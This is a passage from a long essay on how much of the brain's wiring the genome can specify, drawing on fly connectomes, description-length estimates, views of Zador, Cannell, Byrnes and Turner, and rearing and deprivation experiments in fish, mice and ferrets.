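These patterns are hard to separate because related neurons tend to share active genes, form near each other and touch. A statistical link between wiring and any one of these factors may therefore come from another. High accuracy can also be misleading, because only about 1,900 of the 41,600 possible pairs of cells in the adult worm brain are connected. A rule that predicts no connections would be right more than 95% of the time but useless for finding the connected pairs.

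The fly's development shows how neurons could get addresses without a stored list. About 120 stem cells produce most of the neurons in each half of the central brain. Each stem cell has its own combination of active genes and produces its neurons in a precise order. It takes about seven bits to identify the stem cell and another seven to identify one of its 140 or so offspring, which is enough to distinguish the roughly 17,000 neurons on one side. The number of neurons each stem cell produces differs by an average of only 3% between the two sides.

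Another simple rule is that connections become exponentially rarer with distance. *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology and reveals functionally relevant properties of the Drosophila projectome* applies this rule to the fly's wiring between brain regions. The rule can describe the overall layout, but it's too coarse to determine which of several neighbouring neurons a fibre should connect to. Schlegel and colleagues report that work linking genes to wiring has begun in the optic lobes, whose repetitive structure makes the problem easier. Nobody has yet derived the fly's whole type table from its genes.

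### Wiring that the genome leaves open

A fly learns to associate odours with rewards and punishments in a structure called the mushroom body. Its main neurons, the Kenyon cells, receive smell signals from 58 types of neuron. Much of this wiring looks random, although Dorkenwald and colleagues note that later work has found some departures from randomness.

Random wiring has a short description. If 5,000 cells each sample six of 58 types, listing their choices takes about 22 kilobytes, but the rule "sample six types at random" takes one sentence. This fits the forecasters' idea that a learning system can have a short innate design. But the mushroom body depends on an early olfactory system whose neurons and connections are highly stereotyped, so a description of the learner alone omits much of what makes it useful to a fly.

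The FlyWire fly has about 2,600 Kenyon cells on each side, compared with 1,917 in the hemibrain, and nearly twice as many of one type. A genome that stored a fixed list of connections would have no entries for the extra cells. In the FlyWire fly, each cell of the more numerous type receives input from an average of about 5.8 odour types, compared with 8.8 in the hemibrain. Each cell also receives less inhibition, so the balance between excitation and inhibition stays about the same, and the type as a whole receives the same share of synapses in both flies.

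In a mathematical model with more cells, the smaller number of inputs per cell is also closer to the optimum for telling odours apart. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the brain compensates for the extra cells by changing a single parameter. But they compared only two flies, and earlier experiments that genetically increased the number of Kenyon cells found a modest increase in inputs per cell. The response may depend on what adds the cells and when. Poor nutrition in the larva can also increase their number, so the difference between the flies needn't be genetic.

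### Innate differences between male and female flies

Male and female flies behave differently in courtship and aggression, and two genes, *fruitless* and *doublesex*, control much of the difference. Experience can modify these behaviours but isn't their main source, so researchers can use them to study how innate wiring affects behaviour.

Berg and colleagues matched 7,205 cell types that look the same in both sexes. They found 114 types that differ in shape, 262 that only males have and 69 that only females have. The New Indian Express gives higher counts of 138, 289 and 71, and apparently means types when it says neurons. By the 2025 figures, sex-specific and differently shaped neurons make up 4.8% of the male's central brain and 2.4% of the female's.

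The cell types that differ between the sexes are concentrated in the higher centres, while the sensory and motor neurons are mostly the same. Berg and colleagues also found places where the same sensory signals take different routes in males and females, into circuits that control opposing behaviours. A few hundred cell types can therefore redirect much of an existing brain. This is a physical example of a short edit with a large effect, though the edit changes specific circuits rather than improving a general learning method.

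The differences also occur in cells where neither gene is active. At least one of the two is active in about 90% of male-specific neurons, according to The New Indian Express, and the other 10% may develop differently because of neighbouring cells. If so, the genome doesn't need a separate instruction for every altered cell.

### From flies to mammals

A fly's very small genome can specify a detailed brain. By the rough estimate above, the strongest connections between all of a fly's cell types would fit into 250 kilobytes, which is 1% or less of the 25 to 120 megabytes of functional sequence in the human genome. Even if the true figure is ten times higher, this wiring would take up at most 10% of that sequence. It is therefore hard to argue from size alone that the human genome must contain mostly learning rules.

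But having room for such wiring doesn't show that humans have it, and cell types leave far more unspecified in a large brain. Identifying one of the fly's 131,811 typed neurons takes 17 bits. If every type had the same number of neurons, knowing the type would supply 13 of those bits and leave four. A mouse has about 10⁸ neurons, so identifying one takes almost 27 bits. Schlegel and colleagues say that atlases of gene activity divide the mouse brain's cells into as many as 5,000 groups. Knowing a neuron's group would then supply about 12 bits and leave 14 or 15. Position could supply many of the missing bits, since neurons connect mostly to others within reach. Activity, learning or chance would have to supply the rest, and a fly connectome can't show how much each contributes.

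Worm brains also develop differently from mammalian brains. Witvliet and colleagues found that worms rarely remove connections as they mature, whereas young mammals remove many. Because the worm brain mostly adds synapses to an existing layout, it is a poor guide to a brain in which activity determines which connections survive. The cortex may also be less stereotyped than older parts of the mammalian brain, though Schlegel and colleagues point out that it has recurring circuit patterns and that the evidence is less clear for vertebrates than for insects.

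## What the innate specification contains

A mammal's genome might hold a detailed wiring plan, as the fly's seems to, or it might hold mostly instructions for learning. The innate specification is everything that the genome, rather than individual experience, contributes to the brain. It could consist of learning rules, architecture, circuits for rewards and drives, and the timing of development. Nearly all researchers would accept that mammals have some of each, but they disagree about the proportions.

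### Rough sizes for the four parts

We can estimate how many bits each part would take on a computer that already has a program for simulating neurons. This estimate leaves out the information in the genome for growing the cells and getting them to the right places, which could take many more bits.

A learning rule can be very short. Suppose the change in a synapse's strength depends on four quantities: the activity of the sending neuron, the activity of the receiving neuron, the current strength and a reward signal. A polynomial with a term for every combination of these quantities raised to the power 0, 1 or 2 has 3⁴, or 81, terms. At eight bits per coefficient, the rule takes 81 bytes. A brain with a hundred kinds of synapse, each with its own rule, would need about eight kilobytes to specify them all.

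Architecture covers the brain's regions, their layers and the long-range connections between them. A cortex with 200 areas has 40,000 ordered pairs of areas. For each pair, four bits can record how strongly the areas connect and another 5.2 bits can record which of six layers the connection leaves and which it enters, for a total of 46 kilobytes. A wiring plan for the whole brain by cell type is longer. If a brain has 5,000 types, about as many as atlases find in mice, and 1.4% of the possible pairs connect, as in the fly, then listing the connections and their strengths takes about half a megabyte.

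Reward and drive circuits need detectors for the things that matter to an animal. A visual detector could compare part of the scene with a stored pattern of 16 by 16 points, which takes 128 bytes at four bits per point. A detector that recognizes a movement could use a sequence of eight such patterns, which takes about a kilobyte. A thousand of these movement detectors would take about a megabyte.

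Developmental timing determines what an animal learns at each age. For instance, sensory areas of the cortex generally mature before frontal ones, and sex drive rises at puberty. Ten timing settings for each of 5,000 cell types, at eight bits per setting, take 50 kilobytes.

| Content | Assumption | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rules | 100 rules with 81 coefficients each | 8 kilobytes |
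| Layout of the cortex | Strength and layers for every pair of 200 areas | 46 kilobytes |
| Wiring by cell type | 5,000 types, connected as sparsely as the fly's | 500 kilobytes |
| Rewards and drives | 1,000 detectors for moving patterns | 1 megabyte |
| Timing | Ten settings for each of 5,000 types | 50 kilobytes |

The total is about 1.6 megabytes, at most 7% of the functional genome by the earlier estimates. Any of these numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the ranking of the components by size is probably less sensitive to the assumptions. Learning rules take little information to specify because the same rule serves billions of synapses, while each reward circuit has to encode something particular about the world. A forecaster who counts only the learning rules could therefore reasonably expect a design of a few kilobytes. If the rules are of little use without the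 reward circuits, the design could be a hundred times longer.

### Innate behaviour with learning on top

Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, partly because animals become competent so early. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Artificial networks need far more training. One system for answering questions about pictures was trained on more than ten million labelled examples. To get as many answers, a child would have to ask roughly one question per second for much of her first year. Children also receive a great deal of unlabelled sensory data, and Zador accepts that an undiscovered algorithm might make very good use of it. But he doubts that even the cleverest learning algorithm could explain how a colt walks so soon after birth.

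Zador's best example of a complex innate behaviour in mammals is burrowing. Closely related species of deer mice dig tunnels of different lengths and complexity. Mice raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents.

Natural selection should often favour innate behaviour. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a rival species starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If both reach the same adult level, the first species loses fewer young and breeds sooner. Learning is worth the delay when it leads to a higher adult level, as it can where conditions change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

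Zador doesn't draw a sharp line between innate and learned. Rats have place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. A map made of these cells appears the first time a pup explores outside its nest, so the ability to make maps is innate. Each map depends on the surroundings, and a new one forms whenever the rat enters a new place. The genome therefore needs to contain a rule for making maps, but not the maps themselves. Zador thinks innate circuits for faces and language similarly help children learn particular faces and a particular grammar.

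Zador describes evolution as an outer loop of optimization and learning as an inner one. Training an artificial network has to do the work of both loops, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning". If he is right, a child's fast learning isn't good evidence that children have a better learning algorithm than artificial networks do, because evolution has already done part of the work.

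The main difficulty with the claim that most behaviour is innate is applying it to humans. Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring behaviour, and we can't infer how much human behaviour is innate from a list of innate behaviours in spiders and mice. Zador calls humans an outlier, and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where he works, quotes him as saying that people spend at least ten times as long learning as other animals do.

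In his lecture slides, Zador claims that animals learn about as well as people do, and that people have an advantage because culture gives them better prior assumptions. That would weaken the chimpanzee version of the forecasters' argument, because the human advantage would come neither from a better algorithm nor mainly from the genome. But learning from culture probably requires some innate abilities. Zador also notes that Koko, a gorilla, learned a thousand signs but no syntax.

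### A universal learner and a fairly uniform cortex

Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) leaves much more to learning. He hypothesizes that people learn all their significant mental algorithms, and that the innate part is the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial architecture, and a small library of simple circuits that he compares to an operating system. He contrasts this with evolved modularity, the view from evolutionary psychology that the mind is a collection of specialized mechanisms. He isn't proposing a blank slate, because he accepts that the learning and reward machinery is somewhat complicated.

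The synapses hold far more information than the genome, as supporters of this view often point out. But the amount of information is a poor measure of its importance, because a megabyte of innate drives could determine what the brain uses the other hundreds of terabytes for.

The anatomy of the cortex is better evidence. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle noticed that its structure is similar throughout. The wiring of visual cortex, for example, is much like that of auditory cortex. Neuroscientists have long speculated that the whole cortex consists of copies of one "canonical" microcircuit, a small standard arrangement of neurons. People also use the cortex for reading and algebra, which are too recent for evolution to have built a special circuit for either. In people blind from birth, the cortex that normally handles vision can take on other functions.

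However, the areas differ in the thickness of their layers, and some almost lack the layer that receives most of the sensory input in other areas. Zador finds the canonical circuit plausible but notes that each area has its own peculiarities.

A comment on *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* lists further evidence for specialized modules. The same functions occupy much the same places across people, and even across species. Damage to one region can cause a specific and partly permanent disability, such as face blindness. Many newborn mammals can also perform complex behaviour.

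Fibres from the eyes reach the same part of the cortex in nearly everyone, so even a general learner would develop visual skills there. This weakens consistent location as evidence for innate specialization. Losing a specific ability after brain damage doesn't settle the question either. An artificial network also loses particular abilities if someone deletes the units that learned them, and an adult may be past the age at which other tissue can take over. Newborns' behaviour is harder for Cannell to explain, unless circuits outside the cortex control it.

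The cortex plausibly has one basic circuit with different settings in different areas, and probably few researchers think it is literally uniform. Fifty eight-bit settings for each of 200 areas would take only ten kilobytes, so the areas can differ noticeably while adding very little to the description length.

However, a uniform structure doesn't show that tissue is a learning device, because repetition shortens a description whether or not the repeated circuit learns. The retina repeats a few circuits many times, and Zador uses it as an example of wiring that doesn't depend on experience. Evidence that the cortex learns has to come from how it behaves and develops.

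Cannell's view is weakest on the size of the "small library". If the library includes a thousand detectors like those estimated above, it is the longest part of the specification.

### A learner and a system that trains it

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, also thinks that much of the brain learns from scratch, but he assigns a larger role to innate circuits. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex and striatum, starts with random settings and learns throughout life. The "Steering Subsystem", mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains specific logic from the genome. It produces innate reactions and provides the rewards and other signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

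A cortex with "random settings" can still have innate structure. Before training, a convolutional network (a standard design for recognizing images) already has its layers in order, and each unit takes input from only a small patch of the picture. But its weights are random, so its outputs are useless. Byrnes thinks a newborn's cortex is in a similar state. Zador also cites convolutional networks, as an example of how innate constraints on wiring help a learner, so he and Byrnes disagree partly about terminology.

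In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes supports his hypothesis with general considerations about how the brain works, data on newborns, and the relative uniformity of the cortex. He also cites "pattern separation", a kind of preprocessing that may involve random mixing of signals. The fly's Kenyon cells are probably an example, since each samples a nearly random set of odours. A given Kenyon cell may respond to rotten fruit in one fly and to something else in another, so the genome can't specify in advance which cell a neuron further along should respond to, and that neuron has to learn it. Byrnes says he is unsure whether his hypothesis is mainstream.

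This division helps explain what newborn animals can do. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system separate from the visual cortex, which quickly detects motion, faces and threats. Innate circuits outside the cortex could likewise control a colt's first steps while its cortex is still learning.

### What a count of cell types can show

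Researchers make a cell atlas by measuring which genes are active in a very large number of individual cells and grouping cells with similar activity into types. If the hypothalamus and brainstem hold most of the specific innate logic, they might need more kinds of neurons than the cortex does. Asterisk reports that a 2023 atlas of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues did find a disproportionate number of distinct types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Asterisk interprets this to mean that much of evolution's innovation went into the parts of the brain that steer learning, because the parts that learn need only a generic scaffold and a learning algorithm.

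But the number of types isn't a measure of information, because describing a type's connections takes many more bits than labeling it. Going from 500 types to 5,000 makes each label only about three bits longer, while each type accounts for about 800 bits of the half-megabyte wiring plan above. If 4,000 of the 5,000 types were outside the cortex and all types had similar numbers of connections, about 400 kilobytes of the plan would describe types outside the cortex and 100 kilobytes would describe types inside it. This supports Asterisk's reading only if the cortex uses each type the same way everywhere.

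An innate circuit for grammar could use the same cell types as a circuit for vision, just as computer chips perform very different tasks with the same few kinds of components. A cell atlas that only counted types would not show the difference. It could also hide gradual changes in gene activity across the cortex if the software sorts cells into separate groups.

The brainstem also controls breathing, heart rate and eye movements, among other things, and some of its cell types presumably exist for those jobs rather than for training the cortex. Finally, a mouse atlas can't show how much innate structure human evolution added to the cortex.

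The atlas is therefore decent evidence that the mouse cortex uses relatively few kinds of parts, but weaker evidence that the cortex contains little innate information. The pattern also fits Zador's view about as well as Byrnes's, because fixed circuits for fleeing or mating would need many cell types whether or not they also trained the cortex.

A more basic problem for Byrnes is that the brain has no clear moment when construction ends and learning begins. Neurons are active while synapses are still forming, so activity can shape connections before birth. If the cortex has some useful structure by then, "learning from scratch" is at best an approximation.

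### Genes as parts of a program

In *The Birth of the Mind* (2004), which Zador cites, the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that a small genome does not imply a simple innate mind. He compares genes to parts of a program rather than entries in a blueprint. A gene's regulatory DNA sets the conditions under which a cell makes the gene's protein, so the gene resembles an if–then rule. That protein can be one of the conditions that control other genes.

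A genetic rule might have the form "if A and B are present and C is absent, make D". Choosing three conditions from a thousand regulatory proteins takes about 30 bits. Another three bits record whether each protein must be present or absent, and choosing D from 20,000 genes takes about 14. At 47 bits per rule, 100,000 rules take about 600 kilobytes. The same rule can also act in many places, just as a computer program can use one procedure many times, so the number of genes is a poor measure of how elaborate the result can be.

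Core-knowledge psychologists think infants start with specialized systems for reasoning about objects, numbers and other people. The fact that humans have only 20,000 genes does not by itself rule out such systems.

But Marcus's argument shows only that rich innate structure is possible, and only if short rules can build it. Such rules can easily fill a brain with repeated circuits. It is much less clear how they would build a circuit that represents the idea of an object, and a complete account would have to trace that circuit back to particular genes. The argument also gives no reason to favor innate knowledge over learning, since a few thousand if–then rules could just as well build a general learner.

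### Rewards for things an animal has to learn about

Each of these views has to explain how innate rewards can depend on learned ideas. A reward for sugar is simple to specify, because sugar acts on particular receptors on the tongue, and particular nerves carry the signal to the brain. Most people also find a friend's approval rewarding, but no receptor detects it. A child has to learn what a friend is and what approval sounds like in her language, and the neurons that come to represent these ideas probably differ from one child to the next.

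Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that the genome can't specify a circuit that directly detects thoughts about death, family, power or cheating on a partner. He compares evolution to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will probably form some concept of a tree during training, but the engineer can't write code beforehand that finds it, because nobody knows which parts of the network will represent it. By contrast, the genome can connect a detector for cute faces to nerve fibres from the eye, because those fibres are in predictable places.

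Turner concludes that at least one of these must be true:

1. The genome found a way to reach learned concepts that AI developers could copy.
2. It found a way that they can't copy.
3. It can't directly reach the great majority of interesting concepts.

He strongly favours the third. He first put the chance that evolution had found a workaround at less than 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and then lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s critique of research on instinct. Konrad Lorenz had described a chick's pecking as innate, but the critique's author, Daniel Lehrman, pointed to research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. Lehrman objected that researchers who call a behaviour "innate" may stop investigating before anyone has explained how it develops.

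Turner's claim is compatible with strong genetic influence on what people value. *The heritability of human values*, by the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, uses behaviour genetics to criticize shard theory, the broader account of values that Turner developed with Quintin Pope. But heritability concerns differences between people, and doesn't show that genes act on a concept directly. Mathematical ability is probably heritable too, although it is very unlikely that evolution gave people innate knowledge of calculus. Genes could affect mathematical ability through memory or curiosity.

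Concepts might form in predictable positions relative to one another, which could offer a way around the problem. If detectors for edges form first, then those for shapes, then those for people, a circuit might find "person" by its distance from "edge". Turner replies that this would fail in people blind from birth, whose cortex develops a very different arrangement but who still care about other people. His reply is an argument against locating a concept by a fixed anatomical position, but it doesn't rule out other ways of finding one.

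A commenter on Turner's essay suggests one such way, in which the genome stores a few crude examples of trees and the brain later searches for the neurons that respond to them most strongly. If an adult has 100,000 concepts, choosing one takes only 17 bits, so 17 clues would be enough if each ruled out half of the remaining concepts. The hard part is getting clues that separate the right concept from others that usually occur with it, rather than fitting the clues in the genome. Turner doubts that this method works for abstract ideas and counts it among the indirect routes he considers possible but unlikely.

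Imprinting in birds requires even less innate specification. A newly hatched chick follows something large that moves nearby, which is nearly always its parent, and then learns what that animal looks like. The innate circuit doesn't need a concept of a parent, but chicks sometimes imprint on a human by mistake.

Simple clues can also build on one another. Asterisk describes a 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that starts with a detector for events in which one object makes another move. The model learns that the mover is usually a hand. It then learns to tell where someone is looking, using an innate face detector to locate the eyes and the assumption that people tend to look at hands. A child who can follow a person's gaze can learn much more from that person.

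### How approval could become rewarding

Byrnes accepts Turner's point that learned concepts have no labels the genome could use, but he proposes an indirect route to them. It relies on short-term predictors, called "Thought Assessors" in Asterisk's account, which are small circuits that receive many signals from the cortex and learn to predict a particular innate reaction.

Byrnes uses the fear of spiders as an example. A detector in the brainstem responds to small skittering shapes and triggers a jolt of physical arousal. A predictor receives signals x₁, x₂ and so on from the cortex, and tries to predict the arousal *s*. In the simplest version of such a circuit, its prediction is

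y = Σ wᵢxᵢ,

and after each encounter every weight changes by

Δwᵢ = η xᵢ (s − y),

where η is the learning rate. Suppose one signal represents the idea of a spider, and both it and *s* equal 1 whenever a spider appears. With η at 0.5 and nothing else active, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Soon the thought of a spider is enough to cause the reaction, even if someone has only said that there is one behind the sofa. The genome had to specify the detector, the reaction and the predictor, but not where the idea of a spider would be.

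The predictor could easily learn the wrong thing. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the daydream might become frightening. Byrnes thinks the brainstem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider and letting the predictor learn only while attention is there.

His explanation of approval uses the same parts. Suppose your friend Zoe turns to look at you. Detectors for faces and eye contact trigger a signal in the Steering Subsystem that another person is present. For a fraction of a second, this signal draws attention away from your own bodily feelings. The part of your cortex that represents feelings then settles on how Zoe seems to feel, because that fits her best. If she seems pleased, a predictor that has learned from your own pleasure responds to this state and signals to the Steering Subsystem that the other person is pleased.

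Whether that is rewarding depends on who the person is. The Steering Subsystem keeps a value *f* that is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and a level of arousal *a* that is higher when more is at stake. If *p* is the other person's apparent pleasure, or displeasure when negative, then the reward is roughly

r = a × f × p.

A friend's happiness feels good, and an enemy's feels bad. A boss's reaction matters more than a neighbour's because *a* is higher.

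This explains compassion and spite, but not why people want approval. Byrnes argues that the circuit is most active when someone looks at you or speaks to you, and that person is usually thinking about you at those moments. You therefore learn to seek situations where people are pleased *with you*. The genome can produce this desire without defining approval, because it only has to specify a circuit that tends to be active at the right time.

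Byrnes says he is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, but he calls the specific social circuits "much more new and speculative". He can only guess where in the hypothalamus the signal for another person's presence might be. Asterisk, which is sympathetic to the theory, also says its details are far from validated.

Songbirds provide some of the best evidence that a reward can depend on something learned. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorized song or further from it, so the reward depends on the memory. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The genome can evidently build a system that makes copying the older bird's song rewarding, even though it can't contain the song itself.

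Fruit flies appear to have many separate training signals. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body. Byrnes proposes that mammals have hundreds or thousands of predictors, each paired with its own signal from the Steering Subsystem. A thousand signals at a kilobyte each would again take about a megabyte.

Such rewards can have short descriptions because the genome doesn't have to specify what the environment reliably provides. The circuit for approval works only if the child grows up among people who look at her when they are pleased with her, and the song circuit works only if the bird has a tutor.

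## What experience adds: rearing and deprivation experiments

The songbird's tutor and the child's family supply information that isn't in the genome. An adult brain reflects years of such input, so it can be complex even if the genome is small. Hallquist (2012) raised this objection in *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* against Yudkowsky, who in a 2011 debate had called the brain "simply not a very complicated artifact" compared with Windows Vista. Yudkowsky reasoned that at least 90% of the genome is junk and that the rest has to build the whole body, so the brain's design must be small.

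### The objection and the reply

One of Hallquist's examples of learned wiring is a neuron that responded to the actress Halle Berry. Researchers found it in a patient who had electrodes implanted because of epilepsy. It responded to photographs and drawings of her, her written name and pictures of her as Catwoman, but not to other pictures of Catwoman. A brain has no room for a separate neuron for everyone a person might ever hear about, so experience must have given this one its role. Hallquist says such neurons occur only in some regions, and infers that those regions have innate wiring specialized for this kind of learning. But, as with visual skills, a general learner could show the same pattern.

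The objection is easy to state in terms of description length. If *a* is the adult brain, *b* the newborn's brain and *S* everything the senses deliver in between, then, leaving out chance events,

K(a) ≤ K(b) + K(S) + c.

The genome limits only the part of the newborn's brain that doesn't come from the egg, the womb or chance. It places no limit on K(S), which could be enormous.

The usual reply is that AI developers don't need to write the adult brain. A system that started out as simple as a newborn and reached human ability after some years of ordinary sights, sounds and chances to act would be enough. Developers would have to write only *b*, and the world would supply *S*. Turing's plan to build a child machine and then educate it divided the work in the same way.

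I think the reply succeeds against the objection as stated, but it takes "ordinary" input for granted.

A newborn's learning machinery evolved alongside a particular kind of input, and the same genome can produce a different brain if that input is wrong. When the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel deprived young animals of sight, the balance between the eyes mattered more than the amount of light. If they kept one eye closed, the open eye gained a clear advantage in the competition for visual cortex. If they sewed both eyes shut before the eyes had first opened, the cortex developed remarkably normally, as Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024) point out in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*.

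The timing of input matters too. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes critical periods, early phases when input shapes a circuit more easily because inhibitory circuits and other mechanisms that limit change haven't matured. Children also get much of their input from people who respond to what they do, and a recording can't respond. A short program that needs only a camera would be much easier to use than an equally short one that needs attentive parents for ten years.

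A trait called "innate" can still depend on experience. Hallquist calls a feature innate if it develops under the overwhelming majority of conditions in which a species actually grows up. By that definition, expecting a dropped cup to fall could be innate even if every child learns it by watching things fall. The genome's size can't limit how much is innate in this sense, because some of the information comes from the world.

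### How much a child takes in

Vision probably supplies most of a child's raw data. Suppose one eye sends the brain 10 million bits per second, and the other eye adds little because it sees nearly the same scene. At twelve waking hours a day, that comes to 54 gigabytes a day, or about 20 terabytes a year. Ten minutes of looking would deliver as many bits as the raw genome can hold. After 13 years, the total would match the 260 terabytes needed to list the connections in the human cortex.

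But a learner can't use most of these bits. Suppose someone records a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The record takes a million bits, or about 881,000 with the best possible code. Nearly all of those bits describe the chance outcomes of individual tosses. Only the coin's bias helps predict future tosses, and a million tosses are enough to estimate it to about ten bits of precision.

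A wall looks the same from one second to the next, so most of the visual signal repeats what the brain already has. The fluttering of leaves is hard to predict and takes many bits to record, but remembering each flutter would be useless. Nobody knows how many bits a brain keeps, so the table's figure of two per waking second is only an illustration.

| What the count includes, over 18 years | Assumption | Total |
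|---|---|---|
| Signals from one eye | 10 million bits per waking second | 355 terabytes |
| Words heard | 15,000 a day, at one byte each | 99 megabytes |
| Information kept | Two bits per waking second | 71 megabytes |
| Functional genome, for comparison | 8.2% of the sequence | 63 megabytes |

Experience supplies either about as much information as the functional genome or several million times more, depending on how the information is counted. The larger number is a poor guide to intelligence. People blind from birth learn to talk and reason without any of the data in the first row. A cat that lives with a family sees much the same rooms as the children but never learns to talk. How much a learner gains from its input also depends on what it starts with, just as a sentence is more informative to someone who knows the language.

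### Fish raised without sight or neural firing

Counting bits can't show which abilities need experience, so researchers remove the experience and test what still develops. Barabási and colleagues studied the optomotor response in zebrafish larvae, which turn and swim with a moving scene and so stay in place in a stream. To do this, a larva has to tell leftward from rightward motion and combine what it sees over several seconds.

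Fish raised in complete darkness for six days still usually turned in the correct direction when shown moving stripes. The median dark-reared fish made 94.9% of its turns correctly, compared with 96.7% for normal fish. Accuracy was already 94% on the first trial, so the fish had no time to learn the response during the test. Fish raised under a light that flashed once per second did nearly as well. This behaviour evidently needs almost no visual experience.

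Neurons still fire in the dark, so Barabási and colleagues kept other larvae in tricaine, an anaesthetic that blocks the sodium channels neurons use to fire. The larvae stayed in the drug from 36 hours after fertilization, before spontaneous firing begins, until testing on day six. Within an hour of leaving it, the fish made a median of 55% of their turns correctly, slightly better than chance. The median rose to 75% by two hours, 89% by six hours and 93% by 24 hours, compared with 96% in normal fish.

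To test whether the fish learned during those hours, the researchers imaged the brains of three drug-reared fish as the anaesthetic wore off. The neurons preferred one direction of motion as soon as they responded at all. If activity had to tune the circuits, they should at first have responded to motion in any direction and only later developed a preference. Normal fish also needed time to recover after a single hour in the drug, although their neurons took an average of 45 minutes to respond again, compared with 90 minutes in the drug-reared fish.

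This is strong evidence for fixed wiring in a circuit that a larva needs in its first week. But the fish swam less than half as often as other fish, and had hunched backs and uninflated swim bladders. The drug also didn't block all communication between neurons, because they could still release small amounts of transmitter without firing. Barabási and colleagues accept that animals must learn whatever evolution can't anticipate.

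Other zebrafish experiments are consistent with this division. *Retina-derived signals control pace of neurogenesis in visual brain areas* describes larvae that lacked the cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain. The researchers used light to activate neurons that normally receive signals about prey. Four of seven larvae made the tail movement that turns a fish toward its prey, compared with five of seven normal larvae. The samples are tiny, but the circuit had clearly formed in some fish without input from the eye. *Principles of Functional Circuit Connectivity* (Marachlian, Avitan and colleagues, 2018) reviews work on the tectum, the main visual centre of a fish's brain. Its basic pattern of connections emerges without input from the retina, but visual experience affects the fine structure.

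### Mice without synaptic transmission

Deleting a single protein, Munc18-1, stops a mouse's neurons from releasing transmitter. The mice die at birth, but by then their brains have normal layers, fibre pathways and structures that look like synapses. The basic assembly of a mammal's brain therefore doesn't depend on signals across synapses.

Many of the neurons later degenerate, which at first suggested that synapses need transmission to survive. *Dysregulation of Synaptic and Developmental Transcriptomic/Proteomic Profiles upon Depletion of MUNC18-1* reports that in cultured neurons without MUNC18-1, the amounts of 399 other proteins changed before the cells began to degenerate. The changes appeared in neurons too immature to have working synapses, and few involved proteins that depend on activity. The cells may therefore die from the loss of the protein itself rather than from the lack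 of transmission.

The protein may also help neurons reach their places. *MUNC18–1 gene abnormalities are involved in neurodevelopmental disorders through defective cortical architecture* reports that suddenly reducing the protein in embryos disturbs the migration of cortical neurons, whereas deleting the gene does not. Related proteins may compensate when the gene is missing from the start. This makes the protein's role harder to interpret, but the deletion still shows that a brain can assemble without synaptic transmission.

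A mouse's forebrain has only rudimentary connections at birth, so these mice can't show whether finer wiring needs activity. In *Assembly of Excitatory Synapses in the Absence of Glutamatergic Neurotransmission*, Sando, Bushong and colleagues (2017) examined neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, that had developed with almost no release of the transmitter glutamate. Some had smaller branches or fewer contacts, but their characteristic connections were largely intact. The mouse results support the idea that wiring is fixed at the level of pathways and cell types. They don't show that a cortex that developed without activity would work, because normal anatomy doesn't guarantee useful behaviour.

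### Training data from inside the brain

Neurons begin to fire before the senses deliver much information. Waves of activity sweep across the developing retina and help refine its connections to the brain. Some of their patterns are statistically similar to natural scenes. In zebrafish, the retina's output cells start firing on their own about three days after fertilization, shortly before they form working connections with the tectum.

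A simple example shows how waves could train a circuit. Suppose a neuron in the brain receives input from three retinal cells: A and B, which are neighbours, and Z, which is far away. The neuron fires only if at least two of them are active. In 100 waves, A and B fire together 40 times. Z also fires 40 times, but only four of those times with A and B. A connection gains a point when its retinal cell and the neuron fire together, and loses a point when the retinal cell fires alone. A and B each end with 40 points, while Z gains four and loses 36, ending with −32. If the neuron drops connections with negative scores, it keeps those from A and B and loses the one from Z.

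The result depends on activity but not on experience of the outside world. Instead of a list of the finished connections, a genome could store a rule for making waves and a rule for changing connections, both of which may be short. This training adds only those two rules and the chance events to the newborn's description, and a pseudo-random generator can replace the chance events. A brain could therefore learn a great deal before birth without any information from outside.

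The drug-reared zebrafish show that at least one visual circuit can form without such training, but others need neural firing. In amphibians, each tectum normally receives input from one eye. If an experimenter implants a third eye early in development, fibres from two eyes can compete for one tectum and sort into separate stripes. The sorting depends on this firing. A stored plan for sharing a tectum between two eyes would have given amphibians no advantage, so the stripes are good evidence for a general developmental rule.

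Competition may also explain why partial deprivation sometimes does more damage than complete deprivation, as when Hubel and Wiesel closed one eye instead of both. In the mouse's olfactory bulb, blocking one smell channel rearranges many connections, while blocking all of them leaves the wiring largely unchanged. Barabási and colleagues suggest that activity determines the outcome when inputs compete, and that the genetically specified wiring remains when no input has an advantage. If so, the brain has both a default wiring plan and rules that can change it.

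### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

The ferret experiments change the kind of input instead of removing it. Researchers cut the normal inputs to a newborn ferret's auditory thalamus, which relays sound to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye then grow into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex develops with visual input.

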